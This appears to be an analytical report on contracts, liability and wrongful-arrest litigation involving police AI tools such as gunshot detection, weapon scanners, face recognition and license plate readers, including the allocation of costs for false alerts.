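When the New York City Comptroller declined to register the renewal of SoundThinking's contract in February 2025, his office complained that the company faced "no penalties for false positive alerts". SoundThinking replied that it was "wholly incorrect" to say the contract lacked performance standards and penalties, and called its service levels "stringent". This reply addressed a broader claim than the complaint about false positives. The contract has had penalties since 2022, but they apply to missed shootings, not false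 alarms.

Sacramento's contract does not make the credit the only remedy for poor detection, so the city could argue that repeated failures are a material breach, end the contract and sue. It would have to show that the service was worse than what it paid for, because the contract excludes indirect losses. False alarms would be a weak basis for a suit, because the company made no promise about how many there would be.

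### Leaving the contract

The strongest remedy in Sacramento's contract is the right to leave. Either side can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' written notice, and the company then returns the unused part of the year's prepaid fee:

refund = prepaid fee × (unused days ÷ days in the year)

If the contract ended with 165 days of the year left, Sacramento would get back about $240,000. This refund covers only service the city would not receive, so it is not compensation. The contract gives the city no other remedy if it leaves this way. A city that left because the system performed badly would probably also lose its service credits, because there would be no renewal to apply them to.

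SoundThinking has the same right, so the police could lose the system on a month's notice. The rights are less equal after a serious breach. If the city commits one that it cannot fix, the company may demand all remaining fees at once, which could exceed $2 million early in the term. If the company commits one, it has 30 days to fix the problem before the city can terminate on that ground.

SoundThinking may change its service at its own discretion. Sacramento may also terminate the contract and recover the unused fee if the company removes a major feature that the city relies on and cannot substantially restore it. This right would not obviously help if the company changed how it sorts sounds and the police began to receive more false alarms, because every feature would still be there.

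A city that ends its contract also loses access to the audio of past alerts and the records of how the software first classified each sound and how the reviewer reclassified it. These are much of the evidence on whether an old alert was false, and the city might need them to defend a lawsuit. ShotSpotter's text for DeSoto expressly allows the city to keep using whatever it downloaded before termination, but Sacramento's has no such sentence. Sacramento also may not give the data to third parties, except other police agencies, groups that support victims, and community and violence-prevention organizations. These exceptions do not clearly cover a university team that wanted to measure the false alarm rate, although the contract allows disclosures that the law requires.

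A city can use its own contract instead of the vendor's. The City of New Haven (2022) bought an expansion of the same system for up to $1.68 million on its own standard terms. The company must perform "in a satisfactory manner, as reasonably determined by the City", and redo unsatisfactory work at its own expense. New Haven pays on requisitions that list the services performed, so it can question a bill before paying it. The city can end the contract for any reason on 21 days' notice, and that clause gives the vendor no matching right. If the attached exhibits conflict with the city's terms, the city's terms prevail.

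The word "satisfactory" gives New Haven an opening, which Sacramento lacks, to object to false alarms without having agreed on a formula for them. The standard is vague, and a vendor could reply that nobody told it how many false alarms were too many. New Haven obtained these terms even though its purchasing agent had classed the company as the sole source, so a lack of competing bidders does not by itself force a city to accept the vendor's own contract terms.

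Governments can also bargain when a contract comes up for renewal. Lara (2026), in *ShotSpotter stalls*, reported that the city council in Springfield, Illinois, withdrew a three-year, $1.1 million renewal in September 2026 while the mayor sought changes to the agreement. Some governments end their contracts instead, often for reasons unrelated to errors. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, has started a database of canceled plate reader contracts. King (2026), in *Institute for Justice Unveils New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader*, links the growing number of cancellations to a backlash against warrantless use of the cameras.

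### When a regulator opens the exit: Evolv

Many schools that bought weapon scanners from Evolv could not easily end their contracts. The company says its walk-through scanner, Evolv Express, uses AI to tell weapons from everyday objects. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Evolv in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, reduce false alarms and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. It also noted that the contracts generally locked customers in for several years.

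One incident in the complaint shows how a school can pay for an inaccurate scanner and then for the staff to handle its errors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, but told customers that it would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, although the schools had bought the scanners partly to save on that kind of labor.

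The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement with Evolv, and a federal court entered the order on December 5, 2024. Evolv had to notify certain schools and districts that they could cancel within 60 days through a one-step online form. A school could end its contract immediately or at a convenient time, such as the end of a term, and would owe nothing for the period after the contract ended. The order did not refund earlier fees. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the settlement included no fine.

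The right covered only schools and districts that signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. It excluded those that first ran a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after their first deployment, probably because these buyers had tested the product or had bought more knowing how it worked.

The order also bars Evolv from making claims about its false alarm rate, among other things, without competent and reliable evidence. It does not require the company to promise buyers a particular rate, but a school that is offered a figure can now ask for the evidence and have the number written into its contract. Evolv (2024) stressed that the FTC had challenged only how the company described its products in past marketing, not their core efficacy.

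According to Evolv (2025), 5 of the 65 eligible school customers canceled. Their cancellations covered 24 of 237 scanners and about $445,000 a year in fees. All five kept their scanners until the end of the school year. Four other eligible customers bought more.

One explanation is that the schools were satisfied. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, interviewed security directors who praised the scanners, including one in California who had tested them by having law enforcement officers carry many kinds of weapon through. Their publisher's affiliated investment fund stood to gain if Evolv's shares rose, so the selection of interviews calls for some caution. Their article also includes less flattering public records from Dorchester County, Maryland, where the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months. Almost a quarter of scans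 set off an alert, and staff verified 123 weapons, about 0.4% of the alerts. The records show that false alarms frustrated staff and students, but on balance the community defended the system.

A school may reasonably accept that trade, because a missed gun could be catastrophic and a false alarm usually means a bag search. But the students who are searched do not decide whether to cancel. The terms of the offer also gave schools little reason to leave. Every eligible customer had signed at least 17 months earlier and could not recover what it had already paid, and a school that canceled would have had to buy and install a replacement or go without.

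## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

A city that ends its contract can still be sued over an earlier alert. The person wrongly flagged usually sues the city and its officers, because the officers made the stop or the arrest. If the city loses or settles, the contract determines how much, if anything, it can recover from the vendor. Sacramento's gunshot detection contract gives the city more protection than the face recognition and license plate contracts discussed below, but a court could still find that it does not cover false alarms.

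### Sacramento's indemnity

In section 10 of its contract with the City of Sacramento, SoundThinking promises to defend the city against claims over injury to people or property, and to pay the liability and legal fees. The promise applies "to the extent of the gross negligence, or wrongful act, error, or omission" of the company or its staff.

It is unclear whether an ordinary mistake qualifies. If a reviewer mistook firecrackers for gunshots, the city would call that an "error". The company would answer that "wrongful" describes all three nouns, so an honest mistake is not enough. It could add that the clause would not need to list gross negligence, which means extreme carelessness, if any mistake qualified. The contract also requires the company to send an alert when the reviewer is uncertain, so a wrong alert labeled "probable gunfire" may not be an error.

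The indemnity then shrinks by the city's share of the blame. Officers decide how to respond to every alert, so the company can always argue that police conduct contributed to the harm. If officers tackled a man only because he was standing near the location on the map, most of the blame would be theirs. But alerts can carry notes such as "fully automatic", and if a mistaken note led officers to expect a machine gun, they would have a better case against the reviewer. The jury in the injured person's suit may decide only whether the officers acted unlawfully, and the city would then have to establish the company's share separately. The contract requires the two sides to try negotiating for up to 60 days before either goes to court.

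Section 10 also bars each side from recovering "indirect, incidental, or consequential damages" from the other. These are losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as the sales a shop loses when its cash register fails. SoundThinking could argue that they include a judgment the city must pay to somebody else. The city would reply that the purpose of an indemnity is to cover outsiders' claims, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. The City of San Diego's public safety agreement with the company Ubicquia avoids this dispute by exempting the parties' indemnification obligations from a similar bar.

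Except for patent and copyright claims over its own software, SoundThinking's total liability is capped at $1,061,778 (twice the annual fee) or the insurance it has "available to cover the loss", whichever is greater. The cap expressly includes indemnity payments and is cumulative, so what the company paid over one false alert could reduce the amount available for the next. The city has no matching cap on what it might owe the company.

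### Does the addendum cancel the indemnity?

Under the ShotSpotter addendum, the city assumes the risk of its response to an alert. The addendum prevails over the main agreement if the two conflict, so who pays for a false alarm could depend on whether the addendum conflicts with the indemnity.

On the company's reading, the addendum excludes from the indemnity any claim over a decision that relies on an alert even "in part". A false alert rarely hurts anyone until the police act on it, so the indemnity would not cover nearly any lawsuit over one. It would still cover some accidents, such as a sensor falling off a building onto a pedestrian, but not the main risk of the service.

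The city can respond that the addendum does not purport to change the indemnity. The addendum's section numbers match the main agreement's, and the assumption of risk is in section 7, on warranties. The addendum has no section 10, where the main agreement's indemnity appears, and it states that all the main agreement's terms remain in force. The assumption of risk and the indemnity are also compatible. The city bears the consequences of its own decisions, the company bears those of its reviewers' wrongful errors, and the comparative fault rule divides a loss that both helped to cause.

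In a dispute over unclear wording, a customer can often ask the court to read the text against the party that wrote it. Sacramento gave up that argument by agreeing that neither side's drafting would count against it. California law, which governs the contract, still helps the city somewhat. The state's courts generally expect clear language before they let a company escape liability for its own negligence, and a statute forbids contracts that excuse fraud or willful injury.

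The city's reading seems better, mainly because the company's would remove most of an indemnity that the parties left in place. But the company's reading is plausible enough that a city attorney would probably settle for less to avoid a court ruling on it.

New Haven's contract with SoundThinking gives the city's terms precedence over the company's. The city's terms require SoundThinking to indemnify the city for all claims "arising out of or resulting directly from" its services, with no mention of fault and no cap. SoundThinking's attached standard form has the same fault-based indemnity and assumption of risk as Sacramento's, along with a cap. SoundThinking could still argue that its cap applies, because the city's terms do not mention one and so do not conflict with it. Even then, the cap would be twice the total paid under the contract, not twice one year's fee, and could reach about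 $3.35 million.

### A $10 million judgment

Suppose officers in Sacramento respond to a false alert and badly injure a bystander, and a court orders the city to pay $10 million. The reviewer had ignored clear signs that the sound was fireworks, and the company's share of the fault is 30%. If the indemnity applies, the calculation has two steps:

cap = the larger of (2 × annual fee) and (available insurance)

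vendor's payment = the smaller of (vendor's share of fault × judgment) and (cap)

The contractual share is $3 million. What the city recovers depends on the court's reading of the addendum and on the company's insurance:

| Situation | Vendor or its insurer pays | City pays |
|---|---|---|
| The addendum overrides the indemnity | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| The indemnity applies, but no insurance covers the loss | $1,061,778 | $8,938,222 |
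| The indemnity applies, with a $1 million policy available | $1,061,778 | $8,938,222 |
| The indemnity applies, with a $5 million policy available | $3,000,000 | $7,000,000 |

The second and third rows are the same because a $1 million policy is smaller than twice the annual fee. The contract requires $1 million each of general liability and cyber insurance, so the insurance part of the cap helps the city only if SoundThinking carries more coverage than the contract requires. The contract does not require professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, which is the usual cover for mistakes in a service such as classifying sounds.

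If the company is 30% at fault, the $1,061,778 cap reduces what it owes only when a judgment exceeds about $3.5 million. The city pays every additional dollar, so in the $10 million case the company pays less than 11% of the loss. Payments toward the city's legal fees count against the same cap, so they would not increase the company's total in that case.

SoundThinking has a reasonable argument for limiting its liability, because one judgment could cost it more than the whole contract earns. That argument does not necessarily justify tying the cap to the fee, because the possible harm from a false alert does not depend on what the city paid, and companies ordinarily insure against rare, large losses.

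### Face recognition and license plate readers

Linking liability to the fee has a stranger effect when the product is cheap. The City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) includes an order form and terms from Clearview AI, whose software searches more than 50 billion face images from the public internet. Police in the Florida city would pay $11,400 for the first year and $28,500 for the second.

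Clearview's terms require it to indemnify the city only for the company's gross negligence or willful misconduct, or for claims that its training data infringed someone's intellectual property. A wrong face in the search results would not normally trigger the indemnity. The terms also exclude Clearview's liability for claims arising from users' breach of the agreement. Users must independently verify every result, so if a detective arrested someone based on a match alone, Clearview could cite the detective's breach to deny liability.

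The terms cap Clearview's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, "regardless of" its negligence or gross negligence, and make no exception for the indemnity. For most of the first year the cap would be $11,400, or about 0.1% of a $10 million judgment. The first-year price includes a 60% discount, which lowers the cap by the same percentage.

Flock's license plate readers can produce a false positive by misreading a character or by matching a plate to an outdated entry on a list of stolen cars. Flock's *Master Services Agreement* (2025), as it appeared on the Collin County, Texas, agenda that November, excludes liability for "incomplete, corrupt, or inaccurate data" under any legal theory. Flock's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims and injuries that Flock directly causes while installing its equipment. The agreement exempts indemnities from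 its general liability cap of twelve months' fees, but the indemnity clause sets a cap of the same amount.

The Collin County text is better than Clearview's in one respect, because the limits on Flock's liability do not apply in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. The county would have to bring its own claim and prove that level of fault, since the indemnity does not cover it.

The three contracts would divide the same $10 million judgment as follows, assuming again that the vendor is 30% at fault:

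| | Sacramento, gunshot detection | North Port, face recognition | Collin County, license plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the indemnity cover a wrong alert? | Arguably, if the company's error was wrongful | Only for gross negligence or willful misconduct | No |
| Cap on the indemnity | Twice the annual fee, or available insurance if larger | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months |
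| Vendor pays for ordinary carelessness | $0 to $3 million, depending on the reading and the insurance | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor pays for gross negligence | The same range, with a stronger case for the city | $11,400 in the first year | No indemnity, but the county could sue without the cap |

Collin County's contract, unlike Sacramento's, requires Flock to carry $5 million of professional liability insurance. That could help a wrongly stopped driver who sued Flock and won, but it does little for the county, because an insurer pays only what Flock is legally liable for, and Flock has agreed to be liable to the county for almost nothing. If Sacramento's contract had the same requirement, its cap would rise to as much as $5 million for any loss the policy covered, enough for the whole $3 million share in the example. However, Flock's cyber and professional insurance share one limit, so a large data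 breach could use up the money before a misread plate led to a claim.

### When the agency promises to pay the vendor

An agency can also indemnify the vendor in a reverse indemnity. If a wrongly arrested person sued both the police and the software vendor, the city would then have to pay the vendor's lawyers and any judgment against the vendor. Taxpayers would bear the vendor's share of the loss as well as the city's.

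Collin County's contract has no such promise. Each side is responsible for the wrongs of its own officers, agents and employees, but the limits on damages protect only Flock. In Flock's 2024 contract with the City of Everett, Washington, the limits protect both parties. Clearview's indemnification clause frees the company from liability for several kinds of claim but does not make the customer pay Clearview's costs.

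Sacramento's addendum is closer to a reverse indemnity. If the injured bystander sued SoundThinking and won, the company might argue that the city had to reimburse it because the city had assumed "all risks and liability". The city's best answer would be that the clause lacks the words "indemnify" and "hold harmless", which SoundThinking used in its own promise in section 10.

State law can make a reverse indemnity unenforceable. An open-ended promise to cover someone else's future losses commits public money that no legislature or council has set aside, and some states treat it as an unlawful debt. The Texas constitution, for example, forbids a city or county to take on debt without providing for a tax to repay it, and Texas courts have struck down a county's indemnity on that ground. Collin County's contract reflects the same concern by making every county obligation to spend public funds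 depend on an appropriation for that purpose.

Vendors often handle these differences between states by adding a phrase such as "to the extent permitted by law", which keeps a clause in the contract but leaves unclear whether it is binding. A city attorney who knows that a reverse indemnity is void can ignore it, but a small town without a specialist may believe it has to pay.

### What insurers cover

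To cover their own share, some cities buy police liability insurance, others pool their risks with neighboring governments, and many large ones pay claims from their budgets. Police liability policies commonly cover false arrest and civil rights claims based on what the officer did, so they would ordinarily still cover a claim if a mistaken alert led to the arrest, unless the policy has an AI exclusion. An insured city still pays up to its deductible, and its premium may rise later.

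In *How the use of AI is evolving in US law enforcement*, which Risk & Insurance (2025) ran as sponsored content, the insurer Munich Re warns that AI brings "unique liability risks" for police agencies, but also presents it as a way to gather data and work more efficiently.

An insurer that pays a claim for the city can usually take over the city's right to recover from others, including the vendor, but on no better terms than the city had. If North Port's insurer paid out $10 million over a face recognition error and pursued the city's indemnity, its recovery would be subject to the same $11,400 cap.

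The vendor's insurance is changing faster. Older policies typically did not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), claims over biometric technology such as face recognition may fall under cyber, technology errors and omissions, or general liability policies. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the last of which normally includes false arrest. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

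All three concern *generative* AI, which produces text, images or other content. A gunshot classifier or plate reader sorts and matches inputs, so the ISO exclusions should not ordinarily apply to its false alerts. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a broader exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. If a city's own policy contained that language and an officer used a chatbot to write the arrest report, the insurer might refuse a claim that began with a face recognition error.

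An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 is a more direct threat to coverage for false positives. It applies to the use or development of AI generally, and Berkley wrote it for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, which Collin County requires Flock to carry. The county's contract sets a minimum dollar amount and insurer rating but does not rule out AI exclusions, so a vendor could comply with a $5 million policy that paid nothing for a misread plate.

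It is uncertain how common such exclusions are. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, writes that insurers are "fleeing" AI risks and rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to cyber, errors and omissions, and general liability renewals. But in the Insurance Journal article, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, thought some insurers might cover the risk for a higher premium, though she still expected rapid adoption. No leading court decision yet shows how judges will interpret the exclusions.

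In Sacramento, an exclusion for AI errors would also reduce what SoundThinking itself owes. Its liability cap rises above twice the annual fee only if insurance is available to cover the loss, so with that exclusion the cap would stay at $1,061,778, however large the policy. The city can demand copies of the required policies, and it would have to read the exclusions as well as the limits to learn which cap applies.

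An insurance claim can also fail because it comes too late. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. Collin County requires Flock to keep its insurance only during the agreement. Sacramento requires vendors with this type of policy to keep it for at least two years after the work ends. A person who spends years in prison because of a false positive may not be able to sue until both periods have ended.

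## Wrongful-arrest lawsuits and who pays them

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting he had not committed, after face recognition software linked his driver's license photo to an image from a store's security video. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000. The software's supplier was not a defendant in his lawsuit.

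In wrongful-arrest lawsuits involving AI, the city usually pays any settlement or damages. Whether the plaintiff receives anything depends mainly on what the officer knew and told a judge, and much less on how often the software is wrong.

### What the person has to prove

Wrongful-arrest lawsuits usually rely on Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. In an arrest case, the right is the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable seizures. An innocent plaintiff can still lose, because an arrest is lawful if the officer had probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe the person had committed a crime.

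The Supreme Court has refused to turn probable cause into a percentage, so a judge will not simply compare the software's precision with a fixed number. Precision should still matter, because a kind of match that is right nine times in ten is much better evidence than one that is right one time in twelve. But officers rarely know which kind they have, because few agencies measure precision.

Many face recognition arrests follow a warrant, which helps the officer's defense because a judge or magistrate has already approved the arrest. The person arrested then usually has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, by making a false statement or leaving out important facts, and that a full account would not have justified the warrant. Many of these cases therefore depend on the contents of a short police affidavit.

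Qualified immunity can protect an officer who violated the Constitution if earlier court decisions had not clearly established the right at the time. The protection is wider for arrests. In a suit against Chicago officers, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* applied the rule that "arguable probable cause" is enough, so an officer who was wrong about probable cause is immune if a reasonable officer could have made the same mistake.

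The "clearly established" standard is harder to meet with new technology, since few courts had ruled on arrests based on a face match. The Supreme Court has also often sided with officers on immunity. In July 2026, Cushing, a fierce critic of the doctrine, reported in the post collection *qualified immunity* that Justice Sonia Sotomayor had complained that the majority was selective about which immunity cases it reversed.

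A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but Section 1983 does not make it automatically liable for its officers' actions. The person arrested must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Failing to train officers can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, which usually means that it knew of similar violations and did nothing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued in a New Jersey case that Woodbridge Township was liable because it had not trained its officers or adopted a policy on face recognition. If the officer had probable cause, the claim against the city normally fails too. *Alford v. Deffendoll* (State Bar of Michigan, 2026) summarizes a federal appeals decision on an ordinary arrest, in which the officer won on both false arrest and malicious prosecution because there was probable cause.

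A false arrest claim challenges the seizure itself, while a malicious prosecution claim challenges the charges. State law has its own versions of both, along with claims such as intentional infliction of emotional distress. These state claims do not depend on the Constitution, but probable cause defeats most of them, and many states give officers a separate immunity or set short deadlines for notifying the city of a claim.

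### Why the city usually pays

Officers rarely pay damages themselves. State laws, local ordinances and union contracts commonly require or allow a city to cover an officer's legal defense and any judgment over on-duty conduct. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined civil rights cases that ended in the plaintiff's favor in 44 large US jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Officers contributed in 0.41% of about 9,225 cases and paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received.

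Someone who cannot prove that a city policy caused the arrest may still win against the officer, and the city usually pays in that case too. The legal distinction between officer and city therefore matters less to the city's budget than it seems to. If the officer has immunity and the claim against the city fails, the arrested person bears the loss.

Some costs also fall outside any lawsuit. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly arrested. He lost $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but a police report covered by the order survived.

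### Detroit: one settlement and one defeat

Robert Williams sued the City of Detroit, its police chief and a detective. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by his ACLU lawyers, alleged that he spent about 30 hours in jail. It also quoted James Craig, a former police chief, as saying that if officers relied on the software alone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify." According to the ACLU's case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that the detective left facts out of the warrant application and that the city had no policy on face recognition and no suitable training.

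No court decided whether those allegations were true. The parties settled in June 2024, and the agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) states that it is not an admission of liability. The policy terms are unredacted, but the parties agreed to redact the release of money claims. The settlement amount is public because the city council had to approve it, as MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reported. Detroit also agreed to pay attorneys' fees, according to the ACLU of Michigan, so its full cost was above $300,000.

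The policy terms may be worth more to other people than the money was to Williams:

- Police may search only for suspects in robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting like the one in Williams's case no longer qualifies.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead. Their report has to describe any defects in the image, such as poor light, and officers must attach it to a warrant request.
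- Officers may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Officers may not hold a lineup based on a match alone, and may not show one to somebody who did not witness the crime.
- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead from February 2017 to August 2023, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

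Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the department may not propose weakening these protections. An officer who breaks the face recognition policy faces dismissal. All of these duties fall on the police, and the software's vendor is not a party to the agreement.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows why the rule about lineups matters. A man told Detroit police that he had been carjacked in January 2023, and an officer, LaShauntia Oliver, asked for a search using video of a woman who had returned his phone to a gas station. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the sequence:

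1. The search returned 73 candidates, and an examiner narrowed them to Woodruff.
2. A second analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it.
3. The victim picked Woodruff's photo, an eight-year-old mugshot, from a lineup that another detective had prepared.
4. A police captain approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver realized at the detention center that she could not be the woman in the video. Oliver told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate, but Woodruff did not leave until 7 p.m. She then went to the hospital with contractions. The charges remained in place until March 7.

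The parties agreed to drop Detroit from the case in 2024, so Oliver was the only defendant when Judge Judith Levy ruled in August 2025. Levy called the arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" but decided for Oliver, Michigan Public (2025) reported. She found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause, and that Oliver had not known of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. The lawyer said that Detroit had earlier offered to settle and that Woodruff would appeal.

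Every person in the chain had some reason to rely on another. The examiners could expect the lineup to catch a mistake, the victim chose from the photographs he saw, and the prosecutor and the magistrate had his identification of Woodruff. The department had introduced three sign-offs after Williams's arrest, according to its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), and three people had approved Woodruff as a lead. The reviews did not stop the error, but they made it harder to show that the one officer left in the suit had acted unreasonably.

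The lineup was probably the most important evidence against Woodruff, but it was also weak. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting Woodruff that an identification based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive. The software selects people because they look like the suspect, so a witness may pick an innocent person for the same reason.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all leads identify the right person, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. A pick then raises the chance that the lead is right from 50% to 83%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 30% of the time, a pick raises that chance only to about 63%. In that case, a lineup adds much less evidence than the officer, the prosecutor and the magistrate are likely to assume.

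Under the 2024 policy, police could not request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup like those in Woodruff's case. The policy requires more than the Constitution does, as Levy interpreted it.

### The Kentucky ruling on uncorroborated matches

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the check.

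Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. He wrote that there was "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The decision states the law clearly, but it does not establish what Kilmer did, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and evidence could still show that he had more than the match. He may also be able to appeal the immunity ruling before trial. Other federal judges do not have to follow the decision, but future plaintiffs can cite it when an officer argues that the law was unclear.

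Osorio and Woodruff reached different results in the same federal appeals circuit, and the simplest explanation is that Woodruff's case had a witness. Osorio says the detective had only the software's conclusion, while Oliver had a victim who said he recognized Woodruff from hours spent in her company. The cases were also at different stages, since Woodruff had to produce evidence and Osorio has not yet had to. If courts keep drawing this distinction, an officer could avoid liability by showing a witness the software's choice, the step that Detroit's settlement restricts.

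Police must check a person's identity before an arrest whether or not they use AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a Texas woman sue the Broward County Sheriff's Office and its deputies over a mistaken-identity arrest. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represents her, quotes the judge as finding a violation where officers had time to verify her identity and "ignored red flags". The judge also denied the deputies immunity. Meredith's ruling arguably applies the same principle to software.

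### Three pending cases

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, sued the City of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. The following account comes from her complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A woman used a fake ID at several banks. An investigator in West Fargo, a neighboring city, ran the ID photo through face recognition software, which pointed to Lipps's social media picture. Heck then requested a warrant without investigating thoroughly, although Lipps's build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the banks' cameras.

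Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. She was released after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She lost her home, her car and other belongings.

Searching with a photo from a fake ID carries an extra risk, because a match can show at most whose face is on the card, and someone else may have used it. Police could therefore misidentify the thief even when the software matches the photo correctly, and the vendor would probably count that match as a success.

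Fargo can dispute the amount of damages. Lipps acknowledges in her complaint that she was held in Tennessee for several months while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations in unrelated matters. A court could decide that she would have been held for some of that time anyway. Lipps has asked for $10 million, but that figure is a poor guide to what she might receive.

In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, after the Peppermill casino's face recognition system matched him. According to his amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer, Jager, testified under oath in January 2026 that he took full responsibility, that the arrest should never have happened, and that a match of this kind needed corroboration and had none.

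The testimony helps Killinger against the officer, but it could complicate his claim against the city. If Jager knew that a match needed corroboration, Reno can argue that its training was adequate and that he ignored it. Killinger would then have to show that officers generally misused such matches or had not learned how to treat them. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, identifies training as the central question for the city. The ACLU and the Innocence Project are supporting Killinger, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD*.

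The contract terms described earlier may not cover cases like those in Reno and Fargo. The Reno match came from a casino's system, and the Fargo lead came from another city's police. Each defendant city may have had no contract with the vendor whose software produced the match, so even a generous indemnity in its own contracts might not apply.

Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others in June 2026 over his arrest on a charge of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. He told police that he was more than 300 miles away, but they rejected his alibi based on a face recognition match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). He was later cleared.

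The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who swore the affidavit knew of several facts that pointed away from Dillon and omitted them. The image was low quality. A search of license plate reader records indicated that his vehicles were not in the county around the day of the incident. Police believed the suspect was a regular customer, although Dillon lived across the state. If those allegations are correct, the judge who signed the warrant heard about one surveillance system's match but not about another system's evidence against it.

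### A misread plate and a gunshot alert

A license plate alert usually leads to a traffic stop rather than a warrant. Police need only reasonable suspicion for a stop, a lower standard than probable cause, but they can check the alert in seconds by reading the plate.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a stop that police made without confirming a camera's reading of a license plate. The camera had misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, and the resulting number matched a stolen GMC truck. Green was driving a Lexus. Officers ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her. The court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful because the sergeant who made it had not confirmed the plate himself, and it denied him qualified immunity at that stage.

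Aurora, Colorado, paid $1.9 million in a 2024 settlement over a similar mistake. In 2020 its officers stopped Brittney Gilliam's family, ordered children to lie face down in a parking lot and handcuffed some of them. The plate reader had flagged the family's SUV because a stolen motorcycle from Montana had the same plate number. Such errors have continued, according to *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that opposes warrantless use of the cameras.

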